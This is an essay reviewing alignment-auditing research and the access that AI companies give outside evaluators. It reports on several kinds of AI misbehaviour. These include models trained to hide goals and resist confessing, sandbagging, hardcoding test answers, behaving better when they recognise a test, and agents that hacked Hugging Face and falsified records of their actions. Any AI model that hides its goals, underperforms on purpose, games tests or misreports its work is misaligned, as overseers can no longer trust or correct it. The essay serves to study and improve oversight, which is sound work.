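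This model was harder to question than the original. An automated questioner got almost no confessions, even when it knew the model's secret or could write the beginning of the model's answer. Two sampling tricks that had worked 1.2% and 11.4% of the time on the original almost never worked on this model. The success of black-box methods on the original model therefore depended on how thoroughly Anthropic had trained it to conceal its goal.

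The team then tried the SAE that Goodfire had published for the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B. They added up each latent's activation at the token that marks the assistant's turn and examined the 20 latents with the highest totals. One fired where the model was exploiting a bias, for instance by giving a country's population in brackets, adding needless decimal places or recommending a film. It also fired on the made-up documents.

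This is encouraging for open work, since Goodfire's SAE was free and hadn't been trained on the model with the planted flaw. But the team knew what they were looking for. In the ordinary Llama, the same latent fires mainly on chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor who read its usual label might well have ignored it. The team didn't run a contest, and they write that they don't know whether the latent would have led anyone to the hidden goal.

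Because the model and data are public, other people can continue the analysis. The forum post *When are concealment features learned* draws on a comparison of 3,573 pairs of answers, each with one answer that conceals the goal and one that confesses it. It reports 43 latents that were consistently more active during concealment. Some may reflect the wording of evasive answers rather than concealment itself. One of the four latents the author examined more closely fires on stock phrases the model uses to describe itself.

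### Automated auditors

Contests between people are slow to run, and participants can't repeat one fairly once they know the answer. An AI agent can start each run with no memory of the answer, so researchers can repeat the contest many times and measure whether adding a tool raises the success rate.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that investigated the original contest model using chat, interpretability tools and a search of the training data. It found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. If the runs were independent, four would include at least one success about 43% of the time, so pooling many runs helped less than one might expect. One likely reason is that the agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, and several may have fixated on the same wrong one.

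Anthropic found that interpretability tools and the training-data search were both key to winning. This supports the result from the human teams but isn't independent of it, because the model was the same. Anthropic had also used this contest while developing the agent. The agents had trouble keeping track of long investigations, so a tool that doesn't help them could still help a person.

Auditing is easier when the model isn't trained to hide anything. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a person working with an automated agent on five models. The pair identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to openly sabotage the company and flagged neither of the harmless ones.

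### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's interests, and scepticism about AI regulation. They planted each behaviour both with example conversations and with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, for a total of 56 models.

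An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run by making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool.

Three of the black-box tools rely on the fact that a chat model reads a conversation as one long text with markers for each speaker. *Prefilling* means writing the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is", and letting the model continue. *User sampling* has the model write the user's turn, where its training to keep secrets may not apply. *Text completion* removes the chat markers, so the model continues a document, much as it did before its developer trained it as an assistant. In the "scaffolded" version of each, a second language model writes many varied prompts and the agent gets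 all the results.

There were also five white-box tools. One was Goodfire's SAE, and another was the logit lens, which converts a middle-layer activation directly into the words it would predict. The third was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The other two steer the model, one towards honesty and one towards confessing.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access needed | Runs that found the behaviour |
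|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | Control of the input format | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Control of the input format | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Control of the answer's first words | 51.6% |
| None | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without scaffolding | Same as above | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Average of five white-box tools | Activations | about 35% (estimate) |
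| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | Ordinary queries | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Activations | 22.3% |

The white-box average is an estimate from the results for the four kinds of target model. White-box tools raised success by 6.7 points on the easiest kind, made little difference on another, and lowered it by 3.5 and 3.8 points on the other two, so the overall effect is close to zero. Honesty steering lowers this average a lot because it made models report faults they didn't have, which led the agent to pursue false leads. The other four tools average about three points better than chat alone.

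SAEs and the logit lens provided little benefit on any kind of model, though SAEs helped in one case. With chat alone, the agent noticed a model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With the SAE, it succeeded in 8, because latents about regulation and criticism of government prompted it to ask about AI policy. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with either scaffolded prefilling or scaffolded text completion. For a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, no white-box tool helped, while the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs with scaffolded user sampling.

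An agent can fail to use the right clue even when a tool finds it. On a model that cheated at programming tasks by hardcoding the expected answers, the SAE surfaced latents about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. The agent also ignored some useful tools. It never tried text completion without scaffolding in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

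AuditBench therefore measures how well one agent uses these tools, and Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025. A stronger agent or an experienced researcher might get more out of a long list of latents. The SAE also covered only one layer and was trained on the original Llama, before anyone had planted a behaviour in it. A company could train a better SAE on the model it was auditing. On the other hand, the researchers improved the tools using 12 of the 56 models, which may have made some tools look better than they would on new models.

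The hardest models to audit had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confession. On these models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat. If a future model is good at hiding its goals, these results may be a better guide than the overall averages.

A university could afford this kind of comparison. Testing the 13 tool settings took 11,648 runs. If each run produced the full 25,000 tokens at $5 per million, generating the agent's text would cost about $1,500, excluding the cost of running the Llama models or reading the tools' output.

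### Secrets and deliberate underperformance

Two smaller studies also compared types of access. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to act on a secret but deny knowing it. The three secrets were the user's gender, an encoded instruction in the prompt, and a single word that the model could hint at but not say. The researchers asked a smaller language model to guess each secret from their tools' output.

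Prefilling and user sampling revealed the gender and the encoded instruction more than 90% of the time. The logit lens and SAEs also helped, but less, partly because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, which leaves little in the activations to find. Lists of words from the logit lens and similar tools were more useful than written descriptions of latents, perhaps because these secrets were simple enough to express in a word or two. Hardly anything revealed the secret word on direct questions until the researchers combined prefilling with a request for the word in another language.

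The UK AI Security Institute's contest was about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team trained five models, two of which were sandbagging, and another team tried to identify those two. With 160 person-hours and access to activations, the auditors classified only one model correctly, because they caught one sandbagger but missed the other and flagged all three harmless models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, still below the 2.5 that coin flips would average.

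Linear probes for deception did better than reading transcripts, but they also reacted to harmless habits, such as double negatives, that the first team had planted as distractions. The most useful method was fine-tuning a model on one correct answer to a test question, which restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. Harmless models sometimes improved too, so fine-tuning was better at removing sandbagging than at proving it had happened. The teams tried SAEs only after the contest, when everyone knew the answers. SAEs showed some promise, but the teams found no strong evidence that they would have changed the outcome.

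### How the flaw was planted changes the result

All these experiments assume that a planted flaw resembles a real one. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) show that planting the flaw can make one kind of access look better than another. Bau directs NDIF, so he has a stake in white-box research, but the errors they describe can favour either kind of access.

Planting a hidden behavior in a model can make black-box methods look worse than they are. In one published set, small models followed a hidden rule about whether to buy a car. Their makers had trained some of them to answer only "yes" or "no", and these models gave no reasons when asked. An auditor can't learn much by questioning such a model, whereas an ordinary model would at least offer an explanation. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models with a method that did less damage, and the retrained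 models' answers were much closer to the original model's.

Planting can also make white-box methods look better than they are. Training on a narrow set of examples can leave an obvious trace in the activations, even on unrelated text. Cywiński and colleagues had this problem in an early draft of their study, where white-box tools did unrealistically well at finding the secret word. They fixed it by adding ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data.

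Wang and colleagues then made 163 models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama, each with one of three medical biases. The models tended to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, recommend aggressive treatment for young patients, or give Asian patients lower doses. An agent began with ten of a model's answers and had 15 turns to find the bias. Each use of a white-box tool (honesty steering, the Jacobian lens or SAE latents) took two turns.

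All three tools helped with the racial bias, but honesty steering made the agent worse at finding the age bias. The racial bias was also the easiest of the three to find overall. AuditBench has a similar pattern, with white-box tools helping most on the models that were already easiest to audit. An auditor would want the opposite, but with three biases and one benchmark, the pattern could be a coincidence.

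Success with black-box methods depended heavily on whether the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). Wang and colleagues had trained the models only on which answer to choose, so any reasoning came from the original Llama. A model that had learned not to write down its reasons would probably be much harder to audit with black-box methods.

### How much each kind of access adds

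Controlling the format of a model's input gives the largest measured gain. On AuditBench, scaffolded prefilling, user sampling and text completion beat ordinary chat by 16 to 22 points. People usually call these methods black-box because they don't involve activations, but a public chat window doesn't offer them. A developer could let selected auditors use them without exposing the weights. The gains depended on a second model writing the prompts, and they came mainly from models that had learned their behaviour from documents. On those models, scaffolded text completion still succeeded in 82.6% of runs after the stronger training against confession. The gains were smaller on models that had learned from example conversations, and mostly disappeared after that training.

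Access to activations has helped much less on average. It helped the agent moderately on some targets and made it worse on others. The weights also allow fine-tuning, which helped most in the sandbagging contest. But some developers already sell fine-tuning through an interface, so auditors may not need to have the weights for that either.

Access to an earlier version of the model may be more useful than these contests suggest. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a separate experiment in which an agent compared activations before and after fine-tuning and inferred the subject of the fine-tuning much better than agents that relied on prompts. Anyone can make this comparison when the developer of an open model publishes both versions. Part of the advantage may come from the traces that narrow training leaves, so it could be smaller for a commercial model with a long and varied training history.

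Training data is the hardest to assess because no experiment has tested it alone. Every winning team in the original contest had access to it, and Anthropic's agents relied on it. These contests probably exaggerate its value, because their training data contained documents that described the hidden flaw in plain language, which a real developer's data would rarely do. Training data can still help confirm a suspicion, as when Anthropic traced Opus 4.6's answers in Russian to badly translated training examples.

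SAEs have a weak record given how much effort outsiders have put into them. They played a part in the original contest, though the winners also had the training data, and they turned up a promising latent in the open copy. They also helped with one behaviour on AuditBench, with the secret-keeping models and with the racial bias in the medical models. But on AuditBench and the secret-keeping models, the best black-box methods did better, which fits the earlier finding that simpler methods often match SAEs. The AuditBench result is more worrying because the agent didn't know what it was looking for, which is when SAEs should help most.

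Researchers could separate these effects with the open copy of the contest model, which comes with its weights and training data and already has a free SAE. They could give some auditors only the data, some only the weights, some the weights and the SAE, and some just an interface that allows prefilling. With AI agents as auditors, a university group could run each version hundreds of times. The result would apply to a planted flaw in a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Only a company that owns a frontier model could repeat the experiment on it.

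## What access companies give outside researchers

The owners of closed frontier models let some outsiders study the models, and in the second half of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began to share considerably more. Most of what they share is text, training records and conversations with staff. Interpretability researchers need activations, which very few outsiders have.

### Testing just before release

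For years, outside access usually meant testing a model shortly before its release. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, started with informal trials. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies gave it some non-public access and computing credits, but METR hoped for formal arrangements with firm commitments on access.

The practice had become more regular by 2025. OpenAI named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers in a survey response published in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). It gave assessors early checkpoints of its reasoning model o3 as well as release candidates. The government work is voluntary, as OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) states. It has covered the models' most advanced abilities and their safeguards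 against biological misuse. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI credits this work with concrete improvements. Google made similar arrangements for Gemini 3 in late 2025, when it gave the British institute early access and had Apollo assess the model.

Anthropic also let outsiders examine its reasoning about risk. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report in 2025, Anthropic supplied internal documents (some unredacted), answered written questions and arranged interviews with key employees.

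Most academics get much less. OpenAI and Anthropic both have programmes that give researchers free credits for the public interface, but this is still black-box access. Anthropic's fellows work more closely with the company, but much of their published interpretability work, including the circuit-tracer library, uses open models. The outside reviewer Anthropic invited for its Jacobian lens paper also tested the method on Qwen, not Claude.

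Google, Meta and xAI have each published the weights of some models, so outsiders have full white-box access to Gemma, Llama and a few older versions of Grok. They don't have that access to Gemini or xAI's newest models.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argues that testing the finished model isn't enough, for three reasons. A model can do serious harm inside the company long before its release. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester can't see by sending prompts. And a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator, one who works inside the company. But the third problem had already affected its work.

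### Two system cards

A system card is the safety document that a developer publishes with a new model. According to Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo received two early checkpoints less than two weeks before the release. The model often said that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which it did not have time to run, and gave no formal assessment.

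Anthropic's own researchers can look in a model's activations for awareness that it is being tested. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, they found directions that represented being tested and suppressed them during safety tests. Misbehaviour increased in some cases, which suggests that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised the tests. Anthropic still considered Sonnet 4.5 better aligned than its earlier models.

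The British institute and Apollo both tested Sonnet 4.5, but the tests they describe in the card examined the model's behaviour, and they didn't repeat the experiment on its activations. Researchers at Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, later argued from Anthropic's published results that growing awareness of tests might explain part of the apparent improvement. They could dispute the interpretation of those results, but they couldn't choose different directions to suppress or check that suppressing them had no other effects.

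Anthropic deserves credit for both cards, because it published evidence that made its own test results look less reassuring. But the public has only the company's word for the part of the argument that rests on interpretability. Apollo's withdrawal also shows that outsiders' usual method may stop working just when the internal evidence matters most.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to analyse what the agents had done, as described in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood wrote the resulting 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

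OpenAI chose the period the three researchers could investigate, 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The researchers took no payment but accepted free API credits and used about $400,000 of them.

The researchers worked at OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits. OpenAI had planned only the first visit, which lasted two days, but invited them back after they raised questions about how it had put together the data. On the last visit, it gave them a more complete set of transcripts. The extra time helped them correct at least one misunderstanding. They had thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages, was a stage of some project, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

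By the end, the three had over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought, the unedited reasoning that a model writes before it acts and that OpenAI normally keeps from users. To read all the transcripts on site, each person would have had to finish about 72 a day, and every transcript was extremely long. They gave much of the reading to AI agents instead. Greenblatt later wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

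OpenAI had agreed in advance that the researchers could describe the scope and terms of their work in general language, but it could redact any other non-public information. Their private report to the company quoted over 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version, citing intellectual property, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. They say the published report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions.

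Wijk and colleagues list the messages and transcripts, not activations, as the main sources for the investigation. On 28 July, the day before the first visit, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased prototype involved and restricted researchers' access to it. That was a sensible precaution, but it would have made the model's internals harder for anyone to study.

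The text wasn't fully reliable, either. In about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated, agents had falsified the record of some of their actions, though only on a small scale. Activations would have given the investigators a second source to compare with the written record, but white-box tools had mixed results in the auditing experiments, so it is hard to say how much the investigators would have learned.

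METR's own standard for such work is much more demanding. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a full investigation would also examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR expects that to take weeks or months. The agreed scope at OpenAI excluded both training and remedies.

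Wijk and colleagues nevertheless call the exercise an excellent precedent, and they praise OpenAI for inviting them while its own investigation was still under way. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, required by law if companies refuse. Both views can be right, because OpenAI shared far more than it had to but also decided what the investigation would be about.

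### The September pledges and what followed

On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly promised the same and spoke of "employee-like access". Ten days later OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

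At the end of the month, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). A company could satisfy that wording by giving an auditor anything from a week of black-box tests to full access to its training runs.

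Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: METR, Apollo, Goodfire and the non-profit research lab Transluce. The terms differ a good deal.

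| Outside group | Company | What it can study | Model internals | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood, July–August | OpenAI | Agents' messages and transcripts with raw reasoning | Not among the main sources | Six days on site, dates set by OpenAI |
| METR | OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the largest reinforcement learning run | Not listed | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
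| Apollo | OpenAI | Code, data, training results with reasoning text, queries to checkpoints | Not listed | Agreed models and periods, approved staff only |
| Transluce | OpenAI | A handful of models, raw reasoning, internal alignment tests | Not listed | Six weeks, no publication on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models during training | Yes | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
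| METR | Anthropic | "Employee-like" access | Possibly | Small team |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Access comparable to an employee's | Possibly | Anthropic pays |

Apollo Research has one of the more detailed arrangements. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their own alignment or the company's control over them. The team will ask whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that the team will see the rewards and available reasoning from training runs. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property, but not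 because it is unflattering.

Apollo can speak only with OpenAI employees whom the company has approved, though it can suggest others. If another employee approaches the team, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

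These terms give assessors much less access than employees have. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to "employee-like" access. OpenAI responded to the criticism by saying that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

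Transluce's staff can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about such models. Apollo argues that some of the most serious risks arise during internal use, so this restriction weakens the programme more than the lack of Slack access does. The public could learn about the released models but not about the ones that worry evaluators most. Transluce's complete findings will go to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, so somebody outside the management will at least see them.

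### Who gets to look inside the models

Goodfire is the only one of OpenAI's four assessors whose terms explicitly cover model internals. Its researchers will use the company's interpretability platform to monitor training runs and find the causes of unwanted behaviour. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, which seems fair. The work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but it does little for anyone who wants an independent check on a safety claim.

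METR, Apollo and Transluce will mostly query models, read what they write and study how OpenAI trained and tested them. In Casper and colleagues' terms, this is black-box access to the models plus much of the surrounding documentation and data. OpenAI's general description also mentions model checkpoints and source code, so some assessors may receive more than their published terms list.

Judging by the auditing experiments, this kind of access could still be very useful. But as far as the published terms go, the assessors can't repeat an interpretability result like the one in the Sonnet 4.5 system card.

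METR's team at Anthropic may be able to read activations. METR's standard for access, as quoted by Mother Jones, is roughly what an employee who studied similar questions would have, including training code, and Anthropic's own researchers routinely read activations. But in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, a security consultant puts the team at six people and doubts that they can keep up with the company's documents while also designing their own tests. If they have to choose, they may put other work ahead of checking an SAE.

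### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the most specific rules on outside access. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose a systemic risk. They can skip this evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they search for a suitable evaluator and can't find one.

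After a model's release, signatories also promise free access for an adequate number of outside evaluators. This covers the most capable version on the market, its reasoning text if it has any, and the version with the fewest safeguards, but not activations. Signatories can provide the access through an interface, on their premises or on their own hardware. Raw reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards still go well beyond what the public gets, and OpenAI's November programme has drawn attention for offering some of the same things.

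The Code has two weaknesses as a source of independent access. Companies choose the evaluators by criteria they write themselves, and signing is optional, although a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to disclose their use of outside evaluators, but not to give them access. Developers must publish a framework that covers, among other topics, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its framework under the California law and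 also explains how the company meets the EU Code.

Governments can also get information without a company's agreement. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The Federal Trade Commission had opened an investigation of several AI companies by the end of September. A court or regulator can compel a company to hand over documents and might let an expert examine a model. But these proceedings start only after something has gone wrong, take a long time, and leave much of the evidence under seal.

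### Why companies refuse

Companies give four main reasons for limiting access. Someone could steal the weights, which would let a rival or a criminal run the model without restrictions. Information about a model's weaknesses could help people misuse it. Details of training and computing are trade secrets. Outside evaluators also take up employees' time, a concern Anthropic raised after its early work with METR.

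The security worry is reasonable even when the outsiders are competent. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Similar attacks would have been far more dangerous if METR had held a frontier model's weights.

Researchers don't need their own copy of the weights, though. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) proposes that closed developers run outsiders' experiments on their own servers, as NDIF does, and limit downloads so tightly that copying a model would take months or years, even with all users' bandwidth combined.

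A daily download limit could make a closed model's weights slow to copy while still giving researchers enough activations to train linear probes. Suppose the model has a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, and the operator lets all its users together download 5 gigabytes a day. Copying the weights would use up the full allowance for 200 days, and the operator would probably notice long before then. If the model's activations are the size of Kimi K2's, one activation from one layer takes up about 14 kilobytes, so one day's allowance covers roughly 350,000 of them. A linear probe might need only 10,000 for training.

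At this rate, downloading the 43 terabytes of activations used to train a one-layer SAE would take over 23 years. The researchers would have to train the SAE on the operator's computers, where the model runs. They could then download a finished SAE with a million latents in about six days, or leave it there and use it to see which latents fired on their text. Independent researchers could therefore still train SAEs on a closed model, provided the developer also supplied storage and computing time.

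A download limit addresses theft but not the other objections. Someone who can change activations may be able to switch off a model's safeguards, so the operator still has to decide whom to admit and what they may run. Activations also reveal some trade secrets, such as the number of layers and the size of each. Bau suggests that a neutral third party could host closed models to protect everyone's interests. The method already works on large open models, so no technical obstacle has prevented a trial in the two years since then, but no frontier developer has been willing to try it.

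In practice, companies have adopted on-site work. OpenAI's assessors use its devices and offices, so the company can control what they copy. This suits confidential documents and unreleased models, but it takes a lot of staff time and limits access to a few vetted people who can spend weeks in one place. An interface costs more to build but much less for each additional researcher.

Companies could also grade access by risk. One proposal for auditing frontier developers has four levels of assurance, from a time-limited check to continuous verification that should hold up even if someone tries to deceive the auditor. For interpretability, companies could sensibly start by giving vetted researchers the control over input format that helped most in the auditing experiments. They could next share readings from an existing SAE, then let researchers train a new one on the company's machines.

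Legal safe harbours protect outside researchers who test models for safety. Companies' terms of service often forbid the prompts these testers use, so testers risk losing their accounts or being sued. Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that companies promise not to suspend or sue researchers acting in good faith. Signatories of the EU Code make a similar promise to outside evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not disrupting the service or misusing personal data. These promises help people who already have access, but they don't give anyone a model's activations.

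### Depending on the company's goodwill

The groups with the most access try not to depend on the companies for money. METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, and Transluce is taking none for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing. The $400,000 in credits was a large gift by academic standards, but only about 0.6% of the roughly $71 million in commitments METR had raised in six months. OpenAI also let the researchers send queries at an unusually high rate, which may have been more valuable, because they couldn't have analysed so many transcripts in time otherwise.

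Even a well-funded evaluator depends on a company's permission to investigate. Wijk and colleagues knew that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and they write that such considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and there is no reason to doubt them, but most readers would not want an accident investigator to have to choose between candor and future access.

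Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture raises the more familiar problem of payment. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold its equity or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic for its survival, but it has a profitable partnership to protect.

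Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. That is some evidence of independence, but a company that its client has wanted to buy isn't a disinterested auditor. In March 2025, Goodfire's Tom McGrath and Transluce's Sarah Schwettmann were two of Bau's three co-authors on the submission complaining that OpenAI gave researchers no view of its models' internals. The four asked for a national technical standard for access, with a working group at the US standards agency, NIST. Twenty months later, Goodfire and Transluce have private agreements with OpenAI, but researchers elsewhere still have no interface of the kind the four asked for.

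Employees who cooperate with outside researchers may also put their jobs at risk. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Korbak had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, that fear will make it harder for assessors who depend on approved interviews to learn about things they haven't thought to ask about.

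Researchers who use only the public interface also depend on the company. Konwinski describes a 2026 Anthropic policy that let the company give worse answers, without saying so, to users who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic dropped the policy after criticism. An academic whose experiments resembled that kind of training could have published results based on worse answers than ordinary users got, with no way to find out. By contrast, a researcher using an open-weight model has the same file as everyone else.

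Outside evaluators have negotiated the right to disclose the limits on their work. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce has gone furthest and will publish a list of the access it requested, showing which requests OpenAI approved and which OpenAI declined. If Transluce or a later assessor asks for activations, the public will find out whether OpenAI refused.
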